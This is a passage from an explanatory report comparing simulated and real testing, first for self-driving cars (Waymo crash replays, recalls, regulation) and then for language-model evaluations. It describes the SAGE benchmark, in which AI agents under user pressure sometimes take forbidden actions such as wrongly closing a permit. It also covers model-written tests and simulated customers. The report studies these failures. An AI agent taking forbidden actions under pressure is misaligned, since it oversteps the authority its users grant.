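Fremont and colleagues could measure the reality gap but could not say how much each part of the simulator contributed to it. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, approached this by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages. They used a model car on indoor tracks and compared four ways of testing it:

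| Type of test | Car's movement | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | real | simulated |
| Mixed reality | real | real, with virtual obstacles added |
| Real world | real | real |

The tests covered two driving systems. The first used a neural network, trained on 50 laps of real driving, to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The second used lidar to detect obstacles, then planned a path and followed it. Each system drove an easy course, a hard course with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and a course in an unfamiliar room. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

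| System and course | Software-in-the-loop failures | Vehicle-in-the-loop failures | Mixed-reality failures | Real-world failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
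| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In total, there were 5 failures in 29 runs in pure simulation and 7 in 29 with the real car, but the simulator predicted none of the real failures. All five simulated failures involved the camera system on the hard course, where it never failed in reality. The lidar system failed in half of its real runs on that course, so the simulator also ranked the two systems the wrong way round there.

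Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which uses a real car, removed nearly all of this error. The camera system still failed all five hard runs, and it stopped failing only in mixed reality, where the researchers also gave it real images. It had learned to drive from real images, and the simulated ones looked very different. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, views of obstacles scored 0.21 in simulation and 0.93 in mixed reality.

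To test the cause of the lidar system's failures directly, the researchers bypassed obstacle detection and gave the planner the true position of every obstacle. The real car then completed all eight hard runs, up from four. The simulator had missed those failures because its sensor data were too clean. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that differences in perception explained more of the gap in behaviour than differences in movement did.

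Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row. The exact match of 4 out of 8 is partly luck, because that result is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. But the failures also resembled the real ones. Both sets contained two collisions and two lane departures, and the collisions happened in the same place. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the lidar system failed twice, and neither failure matched a real one, since it hit a different obstacle and left its lane at a different point.

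These results come from a slow model car, simple courses and a simulator whose images were not fully photorealistic. The researchers acknowledge that these factors may have widened the gap, though they expect similar problems in full-size cars. Movement could also matter more for a heavy car braking hard on a wet road. Mixed reality also loses much of simulation's appeal, because every test still requires running a real car in a real place.

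They suggest finding critical or failing cases in software simulation and then replaying those with a real car. This would expose false alarms, but replaying only the failures would have missed all seven real failures here, because the car had passed those courses in simulation. Fremont and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing some cases on the track that were safe in simulation.

### How often researchers compare verdicts

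Such experiments are only a small part of the research on driving simulators. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, classified 235 peer-reviewed studies that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. Just over half, 132, compared simulation with reality directly or in matched cases. Most of the measurements concerned how closely a simulation resembled the real thing:

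| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or object detection | 107 |
| The car's behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| No metric | 23 |

The categories overlap, and the table leaves out minor ones. Only eight of the 34 studies of safety outcomes reported whether the car passed or failed, or how often the driving system had to disengage. This is a rough guide to how many studies compared simulated verdicts with real ones. The count leaves out the hesitating-pedestrian experiment, which the mapping lists under collision rates, and it may include studies that reported verdicts without making that comparison.

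*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that combines physical and virtual testing. In a typical check of resemblance, its developers compared traffic movements on the platform with data from real roads. The movements were broadly consistent but oscillated more on the platform, and the developers judged the differences acceptable. That comparison alone does not show whether the extra oscillation would ever turn a pass into a failure.

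A simulation can show that a real drive would be safe if the two match closely enough. Suppose a simulated car never comes within 5 metres of a pedestrian, and testers have shown that the real car is never more than 2 metres from its simulated position at the same moment. If the pedestrian moves identically in both, the real gap must stay above 3 metres. Fremont and colleagues used a similar measure that combines errors in position and timing. At the worst point, their simulated drives deviated from the real ones by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, far too much to support such a guarantee.

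Without a tight limit like that, making a simulator more realistic may not improve its verdicts. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that sharper images can leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the verdict when the car barely brakes in time. They could not determine how many of the 235 studies had traced a discrepancy to a changed verdict. They call for collections of paired trials that report all four outcomes and separate routine cases from borderline ones. Outsiders can rarely do this with the existing studies, because 188 of them released no code, data or other materials.

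### What regulators require

Under the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles (published on EUR-Lex), approval tests "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, such as avoiding a pedestrian who crosses the lane, but each test is required only if the situation it covers is within the vehicle's intended use.

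A manufacturer that also relies on simulation must validate its simulator against real data and explain why the remaining difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test. It must also estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where necessary. But the manufacturer decides, through its own analysis, how closely the simulator must match the real data, and it can choose which measures to compare, such as speed, position or the moment braking starts. The rules do not explicitly require it to count cases of false confidence and false alarms. The authority must assess the documents, but physical tests of the simulator are optional.

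The UN rules of June 2026 set credibility criteria for simulators and require manufacturers to present a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal from April for explaining the draft regulation. Under the proposal, assessors could confirm the manufacturer's claims with virtual tests, as long as the tests stayed within the simulator's scope and capability. If assessors used the manufacturer's simulator, they could repeat its errors.

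Regulators also have to decide which parts of a car a simulation may idealise. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, permits idealised perception in its virtual tests. It combines those tests with physical ones and uses them for a limited purpose. But in the model-car experiment, perfect knowledge of the obstacles made the lidar system's failures disappear.

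The EU rules also require manufacturers to report every year after approval how their vehicles have performed on the road, and to show that this record is consistent with the safety performance assessed before sale. This tests the whole approval process rather than the simulator alone. For rare failures, an inconsistency will become visible only after many vehicles have driven many miles.

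## Waymo's simulated crashes and its record on the road

The EU rules call for manufacturers to compare a vehicle's record on the road with the safety they assessed before selling it. Outsiders can attempt a rough comparison of this kind for Waymo. The company has published simulations of how its software would have handled real fatal crashes, and it publishes crash rates for hundreds of millions of miles driven without a person at the wheel. Federal recall documents describe several failures not included in the crash rates.

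### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

To see how a car would handle a deadly situation, testers can reconstruct a real crash, replace one of the human drivers with the driving software and run the scene again. Engineers call this *counterfactual simulation*. The road, the vehicles and the dangerous manoeuvre come from the real crash, but the new ending is synthetic, because nobody knows what would have happened with another driver.

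In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) simulated Waymo's software in fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, a city near Phoenix where Waymo runs its taxis. Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The researchers left out crashes for which they lacked records, road users other than cars and light trucks, roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, and places that Waymo's maps did not cover. That left 72 crashes with 91 roles to simulate. The software replaced the *initiator*, the driver whose unexpected move started the conflict, in 52 simulations and the *responder*, the driver who had to react, in the other 39.

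An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and other evidence. Its staff did not know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them.

The researchers then had to adjust the timing. Suppose a speeding driver hit a car that had run a stop sign. Waymo's software obeys speed limits, so from the same starting point it would reach the junction later, and the two cars might miss each other by luck. To prevent this, the researchers moved the Waymo car's starting point so that both cars would reach the place where their paths crossed at the same time if neither reacted. They started the Waymo car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other car, then let the software drive.

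The other road user in these simulations never brakes or swerves to avoid a collision, even if the real person did. Scanlon and colleagues consider this cautious, because real drivers often react before an impact. The assumption is usually cautious, but it also rules out bad reactions, such as swerving in the same direction as the Waymo car.

Scanlon and colleagues report these results:

| Role that the software took over | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Outcome about the same |
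|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car.

The perfect score for initiators shows only that the software did not repeat these drivers' mistakes. The drivers had done things like running a red light or drifting out of their lane, and software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane removes the cause of the crash. The software may make other mistakes that no driver in Chandler made, and a collection of human crashes cannot reveal them. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the crashes may not represent those that automated cars would have, and they warn against treating the results as a complete estimate of safety.

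The responder result is more informative, because the software had to deal with somebody else's mistake. But with only 39 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 92%, and even that range is valid only if the simulator and the reconstructions are accurate. The researchers used a single reconstruction of each crash and reported one outcome, without estimating how much the result might vary. All the crashes with recorded road conditions happened on dry roads, and the software dates from February 2021.

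Apart from the reconstructions, Waymo carried out the test of its own system. Its employees wrote the study, and the simulations used its own software, maps and simulator. The paper appeared in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal, but reviewers can judge a method without being able to rerun the simulations. In *Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo was fairly modest about the findings, calling them early results and "one of many indicators".

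### A driver who never looks away

Police recorded that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, and others may have been tired or distracted, so doing better than them is a low standard. A follow-up study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), compared the software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger. Waymo calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Its reaction times come from real crashes and near-crashes in which drivers were watching the road, and it brakes and swerves about as hard as people do in emergencies.

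The comparison covers only the 16 of 39 responder cases that required hard braking or steering. In the other 23, the Waymo car avoided 20 collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early, and was hit from behind in the remaining three. In the 16 cases compared, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and the model avoided 10. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model.

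Waymo's software avoided two crashes that the modelled human did not, and the difference in collisions avoided depends entirely on those two. If neither driver had an advantage, both would favour Waymo a quarter of the time. The evidence on injuries is somewhat stronger. In all six cases where at least one of the drivers crashed, the injury risk was lower with Waymo's software, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, so they provide little evidence about other emergencies. In three of the six, the modelled human had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

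Scanlon and colleagues also designed the comparison to measure only emergency reactions. Waymo's software drives until the danger appears, and the modelled human then takes over at the same speed and position, so any earlier caution or mistake by the software also affects the modelled human's result. In one case, the original driver was driving just below the speed limit and the Waymo car was driving at the limit. The modelled human started at the higher speed, and its crash carried a slightly greater risk of serious injury than the real one.

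This limitation matters when Waymo uses the model to defend its cars after a real crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road*, 2026). Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before the impact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 (Education Week, 2026). If Waymo applied the model as it did in the study, the simulated driver was also going 17 miles per hour when the danger appeared, so the calculation would not show whether a careful driver would have driven more slowly near a school. Federal investigators are examining that question, among others.

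### Crash rates on real streets

The latest peer-reviewed study of Waymo's road record, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025. It found significantly lower rates than for human drivers of crashes with any reported injury, crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, and crashes in which an airbag inflated. The largest total reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%).

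Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

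The published percentages imply that Waymo cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 183 with any injury and 80 with an inflated airbag. The intervals in the table are based on those counts and on the assumption that the human rates are exact.

The human figures cover all drivers of passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. Both the human and Waymo figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

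Waymo did this analysis itself too, but outsiders can check much more of it. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, though the mileage still comes from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage. That method cannot show how often either group crashes, but its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes agree in direction with Waymo's.

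Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to judge their rate of fatal crashes, which is the reason Waymo gives for not reporting those crashes separately. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million that the rule of three requires, but that requirement assumes that nobody dies. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. A single death over that distance would put the upper bound on a fleet's rate at about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate. The US rate is also only a rough benchmark for city taxis, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

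To make its case about deaths, Waymo points to design features, such as software that does not drink or speed, and to the Chandler simulations. It therefore relies on the simulator for the outcome that is hardest to check against its road record.

### Two results of 82%

The simulations and the road record both favour Waymo. The simulated car avoided 82% of the responder crashes, and the real fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the matching figures are a coincidence. The simulation figure comes from 2021 software handling 39 fatal conflicts in one city. The road figure compares the rates of mostly less serious crashes in five metropolitan areas, over many versions of the software, and includes any crashes that Waymo cars caused.

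Even if the simulator greatly overstates the software's performance, and the software would avoid only half of the fatal responder crashes, the fleet could still have 82% fewer injury crashes. Most injury crashes are easier to avoid, and software that obeys traffic rules gets into fewer conflicts. The road record makes it less likely that the simulations were wrong about the direction of the effect, but it does not confirm the outcome of any simulated crash.

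The simulation and the road record also agree about rear-end crashes. In simulation, the software could do nothing to prevent other vehicles from hitting it from behind. On real roads, rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction of any type that Waymo lists for injuries, at 48%, and account for nearly half of its injury crashes. This supports the simulator only mildly, because most people could have predicted that a car waiting in traffic would struggle to avoid being hit from behind.

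Waymo could check its simulator directly by reconstructing the fleet's real collisions and near misses, running the same version of the software through them in simulation, and counting how often the outcomes matched. Other researchers have done much the same with paired track trials. Waymo has the necessary data, because its cars' sensors record crashes in detail. Scanlon and colleagues say that Waymo validated its simulated sensors against measurements from a real vehicle. The sensor readings were therefore similar, but a small remaining error could still turn a near miss into a collision.

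### Cars that drove past school buses

Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. The fault appeared only when the feature and the new prediction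 method worked together, though each may have seemed reasonable on its own.

The first known case occurred on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a news report about a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped bus while students were getting off. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month while studying a rise in such incidents. The company installed new software between November 5 and 17, "following successful validation", and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

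The recall report does not mention whether Waymo had tested the August release with stopped school buses before putting it on the road. The company had foreseen the situation, because it had already programmed special behaviour for school buses. On December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo for every relevant test and simulation and its results (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). No answer from Waymo appears to be public. NHTSA asked an almost identical question in its separate investigation of school zones, but the answer is blank in the published version of Waymo's reply.

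The public documents therefore leave two explanations open. The software may have passed a simulated school-bus test and then failed on the road, in which case the test gave false confidence and Waymo would need a better simulator. Or Waymo may never have run the new release through a scene that triggered the fault, and would need to choose its scenarios better.

The recall report mentions validation of the repair, but the incidents continued. NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas. In early December, staff with seven school buses spent four hours helping Waymo test two of its cars in a parking lot, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Two or three more violations occurred after the test.

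A later incident had a different immediate cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account and adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone could not have found this failure, because the system in use also includes remote workers.

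In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents took place after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated every affected car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). It is too early to conclude that the validation was wrong, because the repair may have fixed the original fault while other causes remained, and NHTSA has not yet determined the causes.

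### Floodwater and closed lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood, in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody was hurt.

On the day of the flood, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, and in May it was still developing a permanent repair. The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before a car encountered the conditions that revealed it.

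The report calls the new limits "additional", which suggests that Waymo had already considered flooding, but it does not mention whether the company had tested the software on flooded roads. In the model-car experiment, the simulator missed failures because its sensor data were too clean. The Waymo car detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly. More realistic images of water would not have exposed this fault if the testers had accepted slowing down as a safe response.

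A third recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned freeway construction zones. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. This recall report also does not mention earlier tests of such situations.

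Confidence intervals that treat each failure as independent, as the usual statistics do, will understate the risk of clusters like these. The cars run much the same software, so if one car can't handle a situation, the next one that encounters it probably can't either. A fleet can drive millions of miles without a particular failure and then have seven in a day. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not have included these incidents anyway, because it counts only crashes and leaves out freeways.

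### Generated driving worlds

Waymo built its newest simulator for events like floods and unusual road closures. It generates scenes from typed descriptions, which helps testers choose scenarios but makes it harder to check how realistic the simulated world is.

Engineers can check a simulation of an ordinary drive fairly easily by copying a recorded trip and seeing whether the software brakes, turns and stops as it did on the road. Dashcam footage shows them what the real road looked like, but it records another vehicle's journey, so they do not know what Waymo's software would have done. For a scene generated from a typed description, such as one with a tornado, they may have neither a matching recording nor a real outcome.

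Neither the Chandler study nor the road record shows whether Waymo's software would behave the same way in a generated copy of a street as on the street itself. The Chandler simulations used the 2021 simulator, which combined a three-dimensional map with movements calculated from crash evidence. The crash rates describe only what cars did on real streets.

The simulator and the car may also share errors. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an individual's notes on the company's published work, describes a design from December 2025 in which a single AI model underlies the driving software, the simulator and the "critic" that evaluates the driving. If that model is wrong about how deep water looks or behaves, the simulator could generate a flood with the same mistake, and the critic could rate the car's response to it as good. Engineers could check the simulator more independently by comparing generated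 floods with footage and measurements from real ones, without sending another car into the water.

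## Tests written or acted by language models compared with those of people

Tests of language models carry a similar risk of shared errors, because one model often does several jobs. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the automated system behind the building-permit scenario, GPT-5.4 writes most of the scenarios, builds the simulated tools, plays the user who pressures the model under test, and judges the result. Researchers can give any of these jobs to people instead and see whether the results change. They have done this mostly in tests of ordinary skills, such as reading and customer service, rather than in safety tests.

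### From seed to score

People still design the tests that language models help write. SAGE's developers defined 16 types of risk, such as trusting misleading documents or drifting away from the original goal. For each type, they described what goes wrong, where the agent's authority ends, and what safe and unsafe behaviour would look like. Experts then wrote seven complete scenarios per type as seeds, and GPT-5.4 followed their pattern to write 100 more for each type. An automatic filter, based partly on another model's scores, removed candidates with serious faults and kept 60 per type, while limiting how many had similar settings or tools. With the seeds, this gave 67 scenarios per type and 1,072 in total.

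Each scenario then runs for up to four exchanges. The model under test sees its task, the user's messages and a list of tools, but not the trap or the grading criteria. If the model looks up an inspection record, software returns an invented one, and if it closes the permit, software marks the permit as closed and logs a forbidden action. GPT-5.4 reads the whole transcript and labels the run safe or unsafe. Averaged over 12 models, 47.1% of runs were unsafe, with rates from below 10% for two Claude models to above 80% for Llama-3.3-70B.

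These percentages depend partly on how many exchanges the test allows. When the developers raised the limit from four exchanges to ten in 180 scenarios, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. Neither limit is based on records of how long people argue with an agent at work.

### Questions written by models and by people

A simple way to check generated writing is to have a model produce a new version of a test people have already written. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) does this for two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests whether it can count, compare and calculate with facts from a passage.

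The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo passages from each test and asked for new questions. With early versions of their prompts, only 37.5% of the CondaQA questions and 25% of the DROP questions met the original guidelines. They then had the model write eight questions per passage, ran them through automatic filters and kept the first that passed. After several rounds of changes, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid, and a person had to remove the rest.

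Sixteen language-processing researchers compared generated and human-written questions, shown in random order. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. If expert approval were enough, the generated tests could have replaced the originals. But the models' scores were quite different:

| Model | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated |
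|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2% | 36.4% |

The DROP score measures, out of 100, how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The CondaQA figure is the share of questions that a model answered correctly for all four versions of a passage, which differ slightly in wording.

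Every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated version of DROP than on the original, but their order stayed the same. On CondaQA, Llama-3.3-70B ranked first on the original version and last on the generated one. The percentages suggest that each version had only about 43 or 44 questions, so Llama led o3-mini by about four questions on the original and trailed it by about seven on the generated version. These differences are reason to distrust the generated ranking, but they are too small to establish the models' true order.

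Gill and colleagues suspect that the generated questions follow the guidelines closely but are less varied than questions people write. Their procedure may also have made the test easier. They dropped generated questions unless at least two of three people agreed on the answer, which probably removed some hard questions along with the ambiguous ones.

Majurski and Matuszek (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. They split documents into sections and had a model list the topics in each section, then write a question, an answer and an explanation for each topic. The model that writes the questions can see the document, but the models under test cannot, so a model can set questions that it might not be able to answer without the document.

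The researchers tried this on 12 collections of documents that already had human-written questions, combining generated questions from five models. Accuracy on the generated questions correlated with accuracy on the human-written ones at 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie on a straight line. With multiple-choice questions, the two tests ranked 13 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. In a separate trial, the researchers used textbooks to recreate six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a well-known test of general knowledge. The accuracy correlation was 0.78, and 111 of the 120 generated questions they checked by hand were completely correct.

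A generated test can be too easy and still rank models well, so the two studies disagree less than they first appear to. For the five models in the table, the two sets of DROP scores have a correlation of about 0.94, although scores on the generated version are 21 points higher on average. For CondaQA, the correlation is about −0.5.

The choice of models probably explains some of the remaining difference. Majurski and Matuszek tested models ranging from a small one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to GPT-4.1, and almost any sensible test would separate models that different. A language model, Llama-4-Maverick, had also reworded nearly all of their human-written questions and invented wrong options for the multiple-choice versions. The same model wrote the multiple-choice questions that best matched the human test, with a correlation of 0.82, but this may be a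 coincidence, because Majurski and Matuszek report that other rewording models gave almost the same results.

Results also depend heavily on which model writes the questions. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, the accuracy correlation was only 0.28. Its questions were very long and so detailed that nearly every model scored close to 100%.

The answer format matters too. When models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, the rank correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.61. Written answers gave even less reliable rankings in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025), a study of *retrieval systems*. These systems search a collection of documents for relevant passages and have a language model answer from them. The study found that generated questions were good for comparing search settings but not for comparing language models.

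They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of systems, the two tests either agree or disagree about which is better, and

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) ÷ all pairs

Five systems make ten pairs, so one reversed pair gives a tau of 0.8, and a negative tau means the tests order more pairs differently than alike. Across four collections of questions, tau for four search settings averaged 0.84 on one common measure of answer quality and 0.67 on two others. For five language models, tau was often low and sometimes negative. These values are rough because there were so few systems, and the researchers did not test them for statistical significance.

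They offer two explanations. The first is that different language models write in different styles, which may raise or lower their scores, whereas the search settings all used the same model and so produced answers in a similar style. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the questions and reference answers and was one of the models compared. The second is that the generated questions were more specific than the human-written ones, and how well a model handles vague questions may be what distinguishes it from other models. One human-written question asks how many state parks Virginia has, and the answer depends on the year. A generated question asks which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009.

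Generated questions therefore seem reasonably safe for detecting large differences, or for tuning one part of a system while the rest stays fixed, but they are much less reliable for choosing between similar models.

### Simulated customers

A conversation is harder to imitate than a question because each message depends on the last reply. The best comparisons of simulated and real users come from τ-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent helps a customer with tasks like changing a flight or returning a purchase. The customer is normally a language model with instructions about what to ask for. Software counts the task as a success if the agent leaves the company's database in the correct state.

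Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%. At that highest rate, it failed about two-fifths less often than it did with people.

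The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The simulated customers also tended to give order numbers and other details all at once, which left the agent less to find out. Unlike people, they rarely complained when something went wrong.

Making a simulator less helpful does not necessarily make it more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which assistants scored lower with simulators trained on real conversations, and attributes the drop to weaknesses in the assistants that cooperative simulators had hidden. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested an agent with four models trained to imitate people, and it did worse with all four than with real people. They instead blame the simulators' trouble with complicated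 instructions, since one simulator sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers also told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point scale.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent in 115 shopping tasks and changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

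The researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer, then chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty: three on which the agent never succeeded, three on which it succeeded once, and so on up to three on which it always succeeded. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in those tasks. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%.

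That small difference is the net result of larger errors in opposite directions. Simulation made the agent look worse than it was on the hardest tasks, which it always failed in simulation but completed 30.8% of the time with Americans. It made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks, where its success rate was 60% in simulation but only 39% with Americans. Across all six levels, the average error was 15.1 percentage points.

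Chance may explain part of the result on the hardest tasks. If the agent's true success rate on a task were 20%, it would still fail all five simulated runs about a third of the time, and the task would look impossible. The shortfall at the 60% level is harder to explain by chance. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shopping tasks with the same simulator, so more runs would be more likely to raise its success rate at that level than to lower it. However, each level contains only three tasks.

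The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were not statistically significant.

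Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the customer was usually the cause. A developer who relied on simulation would focus on the agent's errors and might never work on how it handles a confused customer.

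The people in both studies were playing customers, which may have made the agent look worse. A paid participant can misread the instructions and ask for the wrong refund, whereas real customers usually know what they bought. The automatic scoring is also questionable. Participants in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study considered 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful. They considered a third of the scored successes to be failures or only partial successes. Simulated and human customers led to different scores, but neither score measures exactly how often real customers get what they need.

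### A realistic user can still be a poor tester

Researchers usually check a simulated user by measuring how closely it resembles real ones. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures detect serious faults. They had a simulator replay real, not role-played, sessions in which people and agents made things like web apps and games. They then changed the simulator's setup in ten harmful ways, so that in different runs it would, for example, approve broken work, pursue the wrong goal, stop too early or favour one agent.

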